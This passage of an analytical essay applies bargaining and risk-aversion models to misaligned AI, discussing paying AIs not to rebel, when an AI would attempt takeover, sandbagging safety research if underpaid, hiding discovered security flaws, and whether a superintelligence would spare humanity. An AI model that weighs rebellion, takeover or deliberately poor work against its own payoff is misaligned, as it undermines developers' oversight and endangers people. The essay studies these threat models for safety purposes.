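Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* uses this reasoning to work out what would stop a misaligned AI from rebelling. Suppose an AI wants paperclips. If it makes them openly, its developers will modify it or shut it down, so rebellion is its only hope of making many, and it has little to lose by trying. The developers could change this by paying the AI for its work and letting it spend the money on paperclips, subject to some vetting.

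Suppose an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, the AI gets the whole universe, and if it fails, the AI gets nothing. If the AI cooperates instead, it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise and a 49% chance that it will get nothing. Its utility is u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments.

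The universe is worth so many dollars that its utility is 1 to any number of decimal places anyone cares about. Rebelling therefore has an expected utility of 0.5. Cooperating for a promised payment of x dollars has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). The AI cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which means that e^(−0.01x) must be less than 1/51, and x must be more than 100 × ln 51. That is about $393.18, or $394 in whole dollars. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, it would accept a wage of about 10 cents a day.

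More generally, let p be the chance that rebellion succeeds and q the chance of payment. The necessary offer is

x > (1/α) × ln(q/(q − p)).

A linear AI needs a share of the universe greater than p/q. The next table compares the two when a rebellion has even odds, with dollar figures rounded up.

| Chance of payment | Offer to the CARA AI | Offer to the linear AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | no offer works | no offer works |
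| 50.1% | $622 | 99.8% of the universe |
| 51% | $394 | 98% |
| 60% | $180 | 83% |
| 75% | $110 | 67% |
| 100% | $70 | 50% |

Forethought says that a linear AI would need more than half the universe to settle, even if it were certain to receive it. If it thought people were only 51% likely to keep the deal, it would want nearly all of the universe. People would struggle to earn even that much trust, because an offer of half the universe is hard to believe. An AI that did receive half might also soon be able to seize the rest.

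Neither AI will accept any offer if it thinks a rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as people are to pay, because no payment can be worth more to it than the whole universe. A satiable goal lowers the payment needed, but it doesn't reduce the trust needed. An AI with a 99% chance of taking over would cooperate for about $530 if it were 99.5% sure of being paid, but no amount would be enough if it were only 98% sure.

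Forethought accepts that people may be unable to buy off extremely powerful AIs, and suggests first making deals with less powerful ones, such as earlier systems or the same system at an earlier point in training. These AIs would have more reason to doubt that a rebellion would work, since an apparent opportunity might be a test and someone might be watching. People could pay them to admit that they are misaligned, or to help align later systems.

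An AI would also want payment for small concessions. Suppose developers want it to do safety research that would lower its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, and they will pay it if it doesn't take over. A linear AI would want almost 2% of the universe for this one job, while the CARA AI would want about $2. Either AI might deliberately do the work badly if it were offered less.

The deal doesn't depend on an attitude as extreme as preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. With α = 0.000001, the AI would be nearly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a coin toss for $2,001 or nothing, so its utility is close to linear for sums of that size. It would still give up its even chance of the universe for a 51% chance of $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. That is more than most people earn, but possibly much less than a superintelligent system's work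 would be worth.

Making the AI even more risk-averse causes a different problem, because it will then keep committing small thefts. Suppose it can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. With risk aversion α = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing has 0.09, so it cooperates. With α = 1, even $10 gives it almost the maximum utility. Cooperating then has an expected utility of 0.51 and stealing has 0.99, so it steals, although it would never try to take over the world at even odds.

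### The agent with too little

The satiable agents so far have gained steadily from each unit until they reached their cap, but some needs give no benefit until they are fully met. Suppose an agent needs 10 units to survive, so its utility is 0 with less than 10 and 1 with 10 or more. If it has only 5, keeping them gives it a utility of 0, while staking them on a fight for 100 units gives it an expected utility of p, its chance of winning. It will therefore fight whenever p is above zero.

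With 12 units, the same agent would turn down even a 99% chance of winning everything. An agent with u = min(r/10, 1) is less erratic. It values five units at 0.5, so it would risk them only if its chance of winning everything were better than even.

Fearon's result doesn't cover the agent that has less than it needs to survive, because he assumes that neither side prefers a gamble to getting the gamble's average value for certain. He compares a leader with that preference to a compulsive gambler, and doubts that many leaders have been like that, with Hitler as a possible exception. The agent that has too little gambles only because its 5 units can't keep it alive, and it would choose 10 units for certain over any gamble.

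A neighbour can sometimes avoid a fight with the desperate agent by giving it enough to settle. Suppose the desperate agent holds 5 units and won't settle for less than 10, and a linear agent holds the other 95. If the desperate agent has a 20% chance of winning a fight, the linear agent expects at most 80 units from fighting. It would have 90 if it gave up 5, so it gives them up. Now suppose the desperate agent's chance is only 2%, and the linear agent would lose 5 units by fighting. The linear agent then expects 98 − 5 = 93 units from a fight, so it will leave the desperate agent no more than 7. No division satisfies both, so they fight even though they agree about the odds and would keep their promises.

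A lottery could help, but only if something binds the loser. The linear agent could offer the desperate agent a 3% chance of the missing 5 units, which is better than the 2% chance it would get by fighting. The linear agent would give up only 0.15 units on average. But if the desperate agent loses the draw, it still has 5 units and nothing to lose, so it attacks anyway. Readers of *All About Concave and Convex Agents* found the same problem with the agent that attacks the last townhouse. One suggested that the owner offer it a draw for the house at slightly better odds than an attack, on condition that it deactivate itself if it lost. Another replied that the loser would have no reason to do so.

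Even an AI with a very modest goal could have as little to lose from a fight as one that wants the universe. Suppose it wants only to finish one project, and its developers are about to replace it before it can. Letting it finish, or giving it another way to get what it wants, would do far more to keep the peace than pointing out how poor its chances of winning are.

Fear of a disaster can also make a fight attractive to a CARA agent, because its utility has an upper bound but no lower bound. With α = 0.01, a wealth of minus 2,000 has a utility of about minus 485 million, so the agent will give up a great deal to avoid a small chance of such an outcome. A successful takeover might let it eliminate that chance.

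Forethought works through an example in which the AI faces a 20% chance of a disaster this bad. A takeover would prevent it completely, while a payment of $394 would reduce it only slightly. At even odds of success, rebelling halves the chance of disaster to 10%, but the AI still prefers to cooperate. The curve is so steep at that point that the $394 removes about 98% of the disaster's disutility. An AI that cooperates therefore mainly has to worry about a disaster in which it isn't paid. The chance of that is 49% of 20%, or 9.8%, just under the 10% chance of disaster if it rebels.

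That margin is very thin, and it depends on the AI being as likely to receive and spend its money after a disaster as at any other time. A real disaster could easily disrupt payment. If the chance of payment after a disaster fell to 40%, the probability of a disaster unsoftened by payment would be 12%, and the AI would rebel.

### When the two sides disagree about the odds

So far both sides have agreed about who would probably win. Fearon gives an example of what can happen if they don't. Two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each is certain that it would win, neither will accept less than $80, and no division gives them both that much.

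Linear agents have little room for error in judging their chances. If fighting would take 5 units from each of them, they have no bargaining range once each puts its own chance of winning above 55%. Square-root agents can be more optimistic. Even if fighting took nothing from them, they could still agree until each put its chance above about 71%. If each of two agents needs only 10 units, both can be certain of winning and still settle, because together they ask for only 20 of the 100 units. Because satiable agents ask for less, peace requires smaller concessions and remains possible even when one or both sides have badly misjudged their strength.

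According to Fearon, two fully rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate of how a fight would go, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, so neither can simply believe the other. An AI may find it even harder to prove its strength. If it has found a flaw in the security around it, it can't demonstrate this without revealing the flaw, which its developers would then fix.

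The satiable agent again gains less by exaggerating its chance of winning. Suppose an agent with a 40% chance of winning all 100 units persuades its rival that the chance is 60%. If its goal is linear, it can credibly demand 60 units instead of 40. If it needs only 10 units, it can credibly demand 6 instead of 4.

Goldstein expects AIs and people to disagree about their odds of winning a war more than two human armies would. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's test scores into a chance of winning, and there has never been a war between AIs and people to learn from. Biological and chemical weapons may not harm software, and even an AI's developers have little insight into how it solves problems. These difficulties alone might not cause disagreement, since both sides could be equally uncertain. But AIs may analyse evidence quite differently from people, and so could draw different conclusions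 from the same evidence.

Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident, because many will keep seeing AI systems as docile tools that nobody needs to bargain with. Suppose people are certain they would win, and each side would lose 5 units by fighting. People will then concede at most 5 units. A linear AI that gives itself a 20% chance of winning wants at least 15, so the two sides fight. An AI that needs 10 units would accept 2, which people would concede even if they thought they could win. Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities more carefully and designing AIs that process information as people do. Better measurement should help avoid a fight with either kind of AI, but for the linear one it has to be accurate to within a few percentage points.

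### Would an AI believe the offer?

The 51% in Forethought's calculation is an assumption, and an AI might have good reasons to trust people less than that. Its developers control nearly everything it sees, so they could fake a contract or a bank statement. Developers and users are also likely to make it false offers, to test it or to get more work out of it. And if payment is due years from now, society may have changed so much by then that nobody honours the promise.

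Testing affects both p and q. When developers show an AI fake opportunities to escape, it learns to suspect that real ones are fake, which lowers its estimate of p, and fake offers lower its estimate of q in the same way. A deal needs q to stay above p, so a company that deceives its AIs in every kind of test may gain nothing overall. Forethought describes one remedy, which is to set aside particular channels through which nobody ever makes a fake offer. The company could then keep using fake escape routes without leading its AIs to distrust its promises.

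The most important remedy is to pay what was promised. If the sums are small, a company can build a long record of payments, and a capable AI will know that keeping the promise costs the company almost nothing. This can't reassure a linear AI, because nobody can build a record of handing over half the universe. Individuals could also make personal promises to AIs, companies could adopt honesty policies, and a charitable trust could have a legal duty to fulfil AIs' reasonable requests. Giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts would go further. Forethought expects each successive step to take more effort and earn more trust.

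Waiting doesn't have to add much to the price. If people can't judge a piece of alignment research until five years later, the AI that wanted $394 now would want about $633 then. The wait matters more if it makes the AI doubt that anyone will still pay, because no amount of money can make up for a fall in trust from 51% to 50%.

The same arithmetic helps the developers against rival bidders. Suppose a criminal group, or another misaligned AI, offers the CARA AI the whole universe to change sides. If the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that this promise will be kept, and a 51% chance that its developers will keep their promise of $394, it stays with its developers. But if the outsider has a better record of keeping promises, the same arithmetic favors the outsider.

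How much people have to pay in total depends on whether the copies of a model care about each other's income. One wage of 10 cents a day is enough for all the copies if each cares about the others' income as much as its own, but every copy needs a wage if each cares only about its own. Forethought recommends paying every copy, because the wage would still be tiny compared with what customers pay for the AI's work.

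People also need a reason to trust the AI, and paying it everything in advance doesn't give them one. Once the AI has turned its $394 into paperclips, it may keep them even if it rebels and fails, so it has nothing more to lose. A regular wage always leaves some future payment at stake, but it keeps the AI loyal only while payment remains more likely than a successful rebellion. Powell finds that bargains can break down when power shifts quickly and by a large amount, as it might if the AI kept growing.

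## Does a division last if one agent keeps growing?

Growth can undo a bargain that suited both sides when they made it, even if both keep to it. Suppose two agents hold 50 units each and earn 5% a year on them. The first agent consumes all its income, so a century later it still has 50 units. The second reinvests everything and has about 6,575. The second has taken nothing from the first, but the first agent's share of the total has fallen from 50% to under 0.8%.

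The first agent may not mind its neighbour's growth. If it needs only 10 units, it is as satisfied as ever, and even a linear agent can do as much with 50 units as it could before. The growth becomes a problem if the first agent's ability to keep its units depends on its strength relative to its neighbour.

Even then, the smaller agent isn't always in danger. Suppose each agent's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the total, and the loser loses everything. The growing agent would almost certainly win, but it would be risking 6,575 units to gain 50, and its average holding after a fight would be the same as it has now. If fighting does any damage, a linear agent would therefore lose on average by starting a fight.

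The division is in danger when power grows faster than holdings. If the odds of winning equal the ratio of the squares of the two agents' holdings, the growing agent has about a 1 in 17,300 chance of losing and gains almost 50 units on average by attacking. An attacker has a similar incentive if it can send a small force and keep the rest of its wealth safe at home.

### Why the stronger party's promise may be worthless

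Both sides can foresee the shift in power while they are still equal, and that can start a war early. Suppose they divide an income of 100 units every year, and either could fight once for all of it, which would permanently destroy 10% of the income. At even odds, each side would average 45 units a year by fighting. Next year, one side's chance of winning will rise to 70% and stay there. That side could then average 63 units a year by fighting, so it will accept no less. This leaves the declining side at most 37, less than the 45 it could average by fighting now.

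The rising side could try to prevent a fight by handing over all 100 units this year. The declining side would then get 55 more units this year than it expects from fighting, but 8 fewer in every later year than if it had fought. Seven years of those losses cancel the gain, so a declining side that plans further ahead than that attacks now.

Both states would be better off with a permanent 50/50 split than with this war. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that the rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept, but both know the promise will be worthless later. This is true even if the rising state is sincere today.

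For very patient parties, the condition for war in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) is

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning from one period to the next, and d is the fraction that fighting destroys. In the example, 0.2 × 0.9 is 0.18, which is more than 0.1. Speed therefore matters a great deal. If the odds follow holdings, 5% growth moves them from 50% to 51.2% in the first year, which is enough for war only if fighting destroys less than about 1.2%. An agent that doubled its holding in a year would go from 50% to 67%, and its neighbour would have reason to attack even if fighting destroyed nearly 14%.

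A declining agent that needs only 10 units a year is easier to reassure. It could still get 37 units next year, which covers its need, while a fight now would give it an even chance of losing everything. The rising agent has no reason to fight over the 10 units, since even a certain victory would leave it with only 90. But it might threaten to fight in order to get a larger share. With a 30% chance of winning next year, the satiable agent would accept as little as 3 units, and if it expects to get only that, it does better to fight at even odds today.

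Powell shows that the same mechanism operates when the parties are bargaining over something that is itself a source of power, such as the Golan Heights. This complicates bargains that seem easy for satiable agents. An agent that holds 50 units and needs 10 can give its neighbour the other 40 and be no less satisfied. But if each side's chance of winning a fight matches its share of the units, the agent's chance falls from 50% to 10%. Only the neighbour's goodwill would then stop it from asking for more, so the agent may be wise to keep more units than it needs.

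Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state wouldn't give up some of its future strength. States do this when they accept demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes. In his model, shifts in power never lead to war if the parties can negotiate over what determines their power. A fast-growing agent could similarly agree to slow down, if others could check that it had.

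These models explain attacks by declining states better than attacks by rising ones. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that a rising state should want peace so that its power can keep growing. Yet they count Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak and rising states that went to war.

### Growth by copying

Software agents could grow much faster than 5% a year. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider AI systems whose interests matter morally. Anyone with the hardware can copy such a mind exactly, and people will keep building hardware as long as the copies earn enough to pay for it. Population changes that would take humans centuries could then happen within a fraction of a human lifetime. Competition between copies might also push wages down to the cost of running a digital mind, which could be too little for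 a human to live on.

Each of these minds might want very little, but a population that can always add another member can never have enough. Shulman and Bostrom call its claims to public support "effectively insatiable". Suppose a fund pays $40,000 a year to each of ten billion people, and ten billion digital minds then gain an equal claim on it. The payment falls to $20,000. If the digital population then doubles ten times and the fund doesn't grow, everyone gets $39. Dividing the money according to how much good it does would be worse for humans, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

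Copying dilutes votes in the same way. Bostrom and colleagues note that all the copies of a mind may vote alike, so a mind that wants more influence has a reason to copy itself. A democracy would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let power go to whoever can and will pay for the most copies.

Shulman and Bostrom describe one version of the first option in which a mind that copies itself splits its vote with the copy. If it makes 999 copies, each of the thousand minds has a thousandth of a vote, and together they have no more influence than the original had. They also suggest requiring anyone who creates a mind to set aside enough money for it to live well without further help. They argue that such rules needn't discriminate against digital minds, since societies would probably also restrict human reproduction if people could make a baby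 every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor.

Under these rules, a clan has to support its copies out of what it owns, so it can't claim more from everyone else just by multiplying. It can still get richer by saving, as the growing agent did.

### Do agents that expand end up with everything?

Suppose 1,000 agents start with equal holdings. If 999 of them consume all their income and one reinvests its income at 5% a year, the saver owns half of everything after 142 years. If agents also pass their habits on to their copies or successors, selection will favour those that expand, whether or not anyone intends it.

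In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) applies this argument to the settlement of space. He assumes that colonists have varied values, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that whoever reaches an empty star system first gets it. A colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds", craft that can found new colonies. Suppose two seeds from each frontier colony survive on average. Some colonies could then launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and still not die out. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until each frontier colony has, on average, just one surviving successor. By then, the colonists at the frontier have given up everything that would slow them down.

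Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in such a hurry would leave behind any resources that can't support rapid growth, so the model predicts who leads the expansion better than who ends up owning most of the universe. Hanson acknowledges that slower waves of colonists with different preferences might follow and use what remained, although a wave moving at 79% of the first one's speed would reach only about half the volume. He also leaves open how property rights or coordination among colonies behind the frontier would change the outcome.

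In a 2025 talk on whether good values can survive such competition, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems. In the first, rivals burn up galaxies in a race they would all rather avoid. The home agent and the paperclip agent could agree to stop, since both want something left to use at the end. The second is an agent that values growth and consumption for their own sake, which he calls a locust. Nobody can offer a locust a better outcome than the race, because it wants the race itself. Others can only outgrow it, defend against it or prevent it from arising.

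### Saving like a rival

A satiable agent may be able to keep a stable share of the total by saving what it doesn't need. In the first example, the agent that fell behind consumed its whole income of 2.5 units a year. If it needs only 2 units a year and saves the rest, it has 1,355 units after a century. That is 17% of the total, and its share then settles at about a sixth, because its needs stay the same while its income grows and it ends up saving nearly everything. By contrast, the wealth of an agent that always spends a fifth of its income grows at 4% a year. That agent has 28% of the total after one century but less than 1% after five.

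The satiable agent needs the savings only to protect what it has, but that can be reason enough. For the same reason, it could settle space as fast as anyone else and turn to its own goal only afterwards. Carlsmith discusses this idea as the strategy-stealing assumption, under which agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do and differ only in how they finally use the resources. Instructions for using the resources would add very little to a spacecraft's load. Even if they slowed it by one part in a billion, it would be only ten light years behind after a journey of ten billion light years.

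A small handicap also has limited time to add up, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach, which ends the race to claim them. Growth slows long before that. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) notes that each entity takes up space, so colonisation can't remain exponential. If an agent spreads in every direction at nearly the speed of light, the volume it fills grows with the cube of time, so after a thousand years it grows by only about 0.3% a year.

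Carlsmith suspects that the assumption fails in important ways. An agent that has to protect fragile humans has a burden its rivals don't, and one that refuses to lie or steal has fewer strategies to copy. A locust might also burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, which makes no sense for an agent that wants to use the galaxy.

How much this matters depends on whether defence is easier than attack. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's expected value, but thought serious countermeasures would be necessary if defenders in space lacked a strong enough advantage. Defence alone only delays the point at which a steadily growing neighbour could win. Suppose an agent that never saves can hold off an attacker 100 times its size. A neighbour that starts at the same size and grows 5% a year will outgrow that defence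 after 94 years. Making the defence ten times better adds another 47 years.

Powell shows in a separate argument that permanent defence can cause a war. Suppose each side gets 50 units a year but must spend 10 on arms for as long as the other exists, leaving 40. A war at even odds that destroys 10% of the total income would leave the winner with 90 units a year and nobody to arm against. Fighting would therefore give each side 45 units a year on average, so two linear agents would both prefer it. An agent that needs 10 units a year would keep spending on arms, because its need is already met and a war would put that at risk.

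### Who enforces the division?

A common authority could instead protect what each agent holds. If it enforces property rights regardless of the owner's strength, the agent with 50 units is as safe with 0.8% of the total as it was with half. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that whether our descendants plunder their surroundings or live sustainably depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

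Guaranteeing shares of the total is much more demanding than guaranteeing fixed amounts. To restore an equal split after a century, the authority would have to take about 3,260 units from the agent that saved and give them to the one that didn't. If the saver expected this, it would have much less reason to invest. A satiable agent doesn't need such a transfer because a fixed amount is enough for it.

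Either guarantee can fail if the authority comes to depend on the agents it is supposed to restrain. If one side eventually supplies most of the taxes, soldiers or votes, relative power matters again. Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do very well than to keep one side from later overpowering the other. One approach they suggest is to create a large majority of contented digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement and will design their successors to want the same. They also ask whether engineering minds to consent in this way would be objectionable.

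An authority that tried to prevent locusts altogether might have to control who can reproduce, settle new territory or build weapons. Carlsmith worries about tyranny and stagnation as well as competition. The authority would also have to act early. Hanson doubts that anyone could enforce property rights in empty star systems against seeds already travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

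## Would a much stronger insatiable agent leave others a small share?

If no authority enforces a division, the weaker agents keep only what the strongest one leaves them. Suppose a linear agent could take everything at almost no risk. Its neighbours can't deter it, and they have little to bargain with, because a linear agent that is sure to win concedes nothing to avoid a fight. They keep something only if the agent gives it to them, or leaves it to them in exchange for something it can't get more easily by taking over.

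An agent that could attack its neighbours at almost no risk may still have reason to settle. If attacking carried a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything, the agent would do better to leave them any share up to a millionth of all resources. In a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, that is a hundred thousand stars, far more than people who want houses and gardens could use. The neighbours are entirely at the agent's mercy only if the risk of attacking is smaller than the share they need, or if leaving them in place is itself a danger to the agent.

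### The case for a small gift

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its output would give everyone in the world an excellent life and prevent widespread poverty. The difference between giving 0.1% and giving nothing matters most for this state, but matters little for a poor state, whose 0.1% would not do much good. In an extreme case, it may hardly matter whether the rich state gives 0.1%, 1% or 10%. They similarly describe a basic income of $40,000, paid for with 5% of a vastly larger economy. The argument for a basic income gets stronger as the economy grows, partly because introducing one today might lead many people to stop working.

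Leaving others a small share is the idea behind epsilon-magnanimity, named after the usual mathematical symbol for a tiny positive quantity. It covers values that take few resources to satisfy and have at least a little support and no direct opposition, so that they lose out today only because resources are short. For someone with such values, a guaranteed 0.1% of all resources is better than a coin toss between 20% and nothing, even though the toss averages a hundred times as much. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that in a very rich future, raising the average level of altruism matters less than making sure it doesn't end up at zero.

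They give three reasons for wanting this. Many people alive now would prefer such a future, especially those who currently lack the resources to achieve their modest aims. It is also a wise response to moral uncertainty, since a powerful actor that thinks a moral claim might be true can honour it at a trivial sacrifice. Finally, actors that want to be generous, recognise a duty to be, or would merely like "to not be a complete jerk" have a reason to make a special effort.

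These are good reasons for people to arrange such a future while they still can, either by keeping many actors influential or by making sure that any extremely powerful actor is magnanimous. But they don't apply to an agent that is already in control and doesn't care about morality, generosity or what people prefer.

### Does wealth make an agent more generous?

Bostrom and colleagues also describe a social planner who cares mostly about giving people the meat they want, and a little about animals. When the economy is small, she allows factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. As the economy grows, she eventually starts to discourage it, no matter how little she cares about animals, as long as she cares at all.

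This works if the planner's main goal has diminishing returns. Suppose she values people's consumption logarithmically and would give up 0.1% of it to end factory farming, which would cost $1 trillion a year. When people consume $100 trillion a year, the cost is 1% of consumption, ten times what she would pay. Once they consume more than $1,000 trillion a year, the cost is below 0.1% and she pays it. A planner who cared a thousandth as much would also pay eventually, when consumption was about a thousand times higher still.

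If the planner's main goal is linear, growth doesn't change her decision. Suppose she would give up at most $100 billion a year for the animals, and the price is still $1 trillion. She refuses whether people consume $100 trillion or a billion times as much. The price becomes a much smaller share of her wealth, but each dollar is worth as much to her as before.

### A gap for the sunlight

Yudkowsky made a similar point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, a 2024 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He was replying to people who expect superintelligent AI to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagines a superintelligence that builds a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, and asks whether it would leave a gap for light to reach Earth.

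The gap would be tiny. If R is Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun, Earth blocks a disc of area πR² out of a sphere of area 4πd², so its share of the Sun's output is

R²/(4d²) = (6.4 × 10⁶)²/(4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Arnault would hardly notice the loss, but he still won't send $77 to someone just because they ask for it.

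Arnault spends money on things he cares about, and Yudkowsky doesn't deny it. Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault gave $77 each to random causes, he would run out of money before funding three billion of them, so any particular cause would probably get nothing. That comparison seems too pessimistic about an AI that people built and trained, since people wouldn't be a random cause to it. But Yudkowsky intends the example to show only that being rich isn't a reason to give, which is correct for a linear agent.

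It would take very little concern to change the result. Suppose the AI's utility is

u = (1 − w)s + wh,

where s is the share of the Sun's output that it uses for its own goal, h is 1 if people keep their sunlight and 0 if they don't, and w is the weight it gives to people. Leaving the gap lowers s by 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and raises h from 0 to 1, so the AI leaves it if w is greater than about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A weight of one in two billion is enough. If w is zero, the AI closes the gap, and it would do so even if the gap were a million times smaller.

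The calculation assumes that the AI's concern for people is satiable, so that it cares whether they have enough. If it instead valued each unit of resources in human hands a billionth as much as a unit in its own, people would get nothing, because every unit would do more for the AI's own goal. So an AI that cares slightly about people won't always leave them a small share. It has to value their having the first few units more than its own use of them, which it could if people need those units to survive.

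### What else would the AI give up?

Sunlight may be the smallest part of what an AI would have to give up to spare humanity. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that an AI's industrial expansion would kill people by default, perhaps by boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for energy and materials. People would die if keeping them alive took more than the AI was motivated to give up. A participant in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, an online debate that followed Yudkowsky's essay, adds that the burden of sparing people is greatest at the start, when humanity is largest relative to the AI.

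For a linear agent that doesn't discount the future, this early burden matters mainly because it delays everything else. Suppose the expansion of the universe puts one ten-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of range every year. If sparing the Earth slows the AI by a year, the AI loses a ten-billionth of everything it could have reached. The gap in the shell matters far less. If the AI could reach 10²⁰ stars, Earth's sunlight would be less than one part in 10²⁹ of their total output, and a one-second delay would lose the AI about 700 billion times as much. Even so, a weight on human survival of slightly more than one in ten billion, relative to everything the AI could reach, would justify a year's delay. A century's delay would require a weight of about one in a hundred million.

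In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare people's situation with a powerful AI to chimpanzees' situation with people. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, even though many people care about them and hardly anyone wishes them harm. People destroy the chimpanzees' habitat to get land and wood. They can use that territory as well as their own, and an AI could likewise use Earth's resources as well as those of other places.

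People's treatment of chimpanzees is good evidence that weak concern fails when acting on it takes a noticeable sacrifice. A farmer who clears forest to feed his family would lose far more than a ten-billionth of his income if he stopped. If people had the resources of a galaxy, they would probably set aside plenty of forest for chimpanzees, as Bostrom and colleagues' planner would. The comparison therefore gives more reason to worry about an AI that doesn't care at all, or one that has to act while Earth is still most of what it owns, than about a rich AI that cares slightly.

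### How likely is slight concern?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in comments on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that an AI might well care enough about people to leave them a small share. He argues that people care a little about weak agents and about what those agents want. Someone who cares about cows wants the actual cows to get what they want, and wouldn't be content to replace them with prettier cow-shaped objects. He thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents exist. An AI could care a thousand times less than that and still leave people their sunlight.

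Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, partly because of fighting during the takeover and other causes unrelated to indifference. He objects to claims of near-certainty. Soares paraphrased his argument roughly as follows: The only intelligent minds we have seen turned out to care a little, which suggests perhaps even odds that the next kind will too. Arguments about the peculiarities of human evolution might lower this to 10%, but not to 0.1%.

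Yudkowsky lists about ten peculiarities that made people kind, such as the need to trade favours, the habit of using empathy to predict others, and brains too limited to track exactly who owed what. As Christiano summarises his view, evolved aliens might have a 5% chance of being kind, and AI systems nearly none. Christiano replies that ten separate causes make kindness look less like a fluke, since other minds would probably have some causes of their own. This seems right if each cause adds a little kindness, but not if kindness required most of them together.

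AI systems also learn from human writing and might pick up some kindness from it. Several participants in the debate after Yudkowsky's essay think that this, along with training to be helpful and harmless, makes them considerably more likely to care slightly about others. But the kindness in human writing varies enormously. Humans have included both St Francis, who preached to animals, and Hitler, and people often have no concern at all for those outside their own group.

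Competition could remove the concern for humans that training gave AI systems, because that concern is a small burden and selection favours the systems that expand fastest. One participant notes that a patient AI could keep up with its rivals first and act on its concern later. But the AIs would still have to make a firm agreement with each other before the concern disappeared, and keep people alive in the meantime.

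### Concern of the wrong kind

Even if an AI spent a billionth of the universe's resources on people, they might not like the result. *If Anyone Builds It* describes several ways in which an AI could care slightly that "free people" should get "what they want". It could grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity to end. It could enforce the values of the 2020s forever, even if people outgrew them. It could count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it could copy everyone's brain into a simulation and leave them alone, so that the first person to master the controls became a permanent dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

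They also argue that an AI's preferences would interfere with one another. Many people want to preserve nature, but with enough power they would probably remove the parasites that eat other animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve people might similarly want to change them. In the comment thread, Soares said that he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if he could spend the same $5 helping them become wiser creatures that understood friendship. Even if sparing people took few resources, an AI would not do it if it could use the same resources for something it liked slightly better than people as they are.

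Christiano thinks this misunderstands ordinary concern. Someone who tries to help other creatures and finds that they hate the help will usually try something else. An AI wouldn't need a complete theory of human welfare to notice that people don't want to die. Another commenter argued similarly that anyone afraid of harming aliens by helping them can leave them alone. People on Earth would be much better off left alone with their sunlight than in most of the examples above.

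But the AI has to care about the people who exist, not just about there being some good lives. One commenter wished chickens well and would give up a lot to end factory farming, yet would be content with a future without chickens. An AI with that attitude to people might treat living people kindly but would see no loss in a future without people.

An AI's small preferences could also be hostile. A participant asked why an AI that devotes a trillionth of its concern to weak agents couldn't devote another trillionth to watching its enemies suffer or to exercising power over others. The participant suggested that death might then be preferable. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about people in ways that conflict with what they want, but he was arguing only against the claim that it would be too indifferent to spare them.

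A rich agent can satisfy both a slight wish for forests and a slight wish for museums, because it has room for both. But it can't both leave the same eight billion people in peace and torment them, so it acts on the stronger wish however rich it is. This is why epsilon-magnanimity covers only values that nobody directly opposes.

Even an agent with no concern for people might spare them if it thought somebody else cared. Another participant in the debate after Yudkowsky's essay argues that an AI could suspect it was in a simulation, or could trade acausally with distant civilisations that wanted humanity to survive. On this view, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything would be enough to make the AI leave people their sunlight. The weakness of such arguments is that the AI would also have to consider the tiny chance that somebody would reward it for using the sunlight more efficiently.

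### Does trade protect the weaker party?

People might instead try to earn their share through trade. A common objection is that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with humans, just as humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that ants could do useful work for humans, such as cleaning pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, driving other insects off crops, or looking for leaks inside walls. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar, and she estimates that they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for about $5 a day. Light cleaning by people costs around $35 an hour in the United States.

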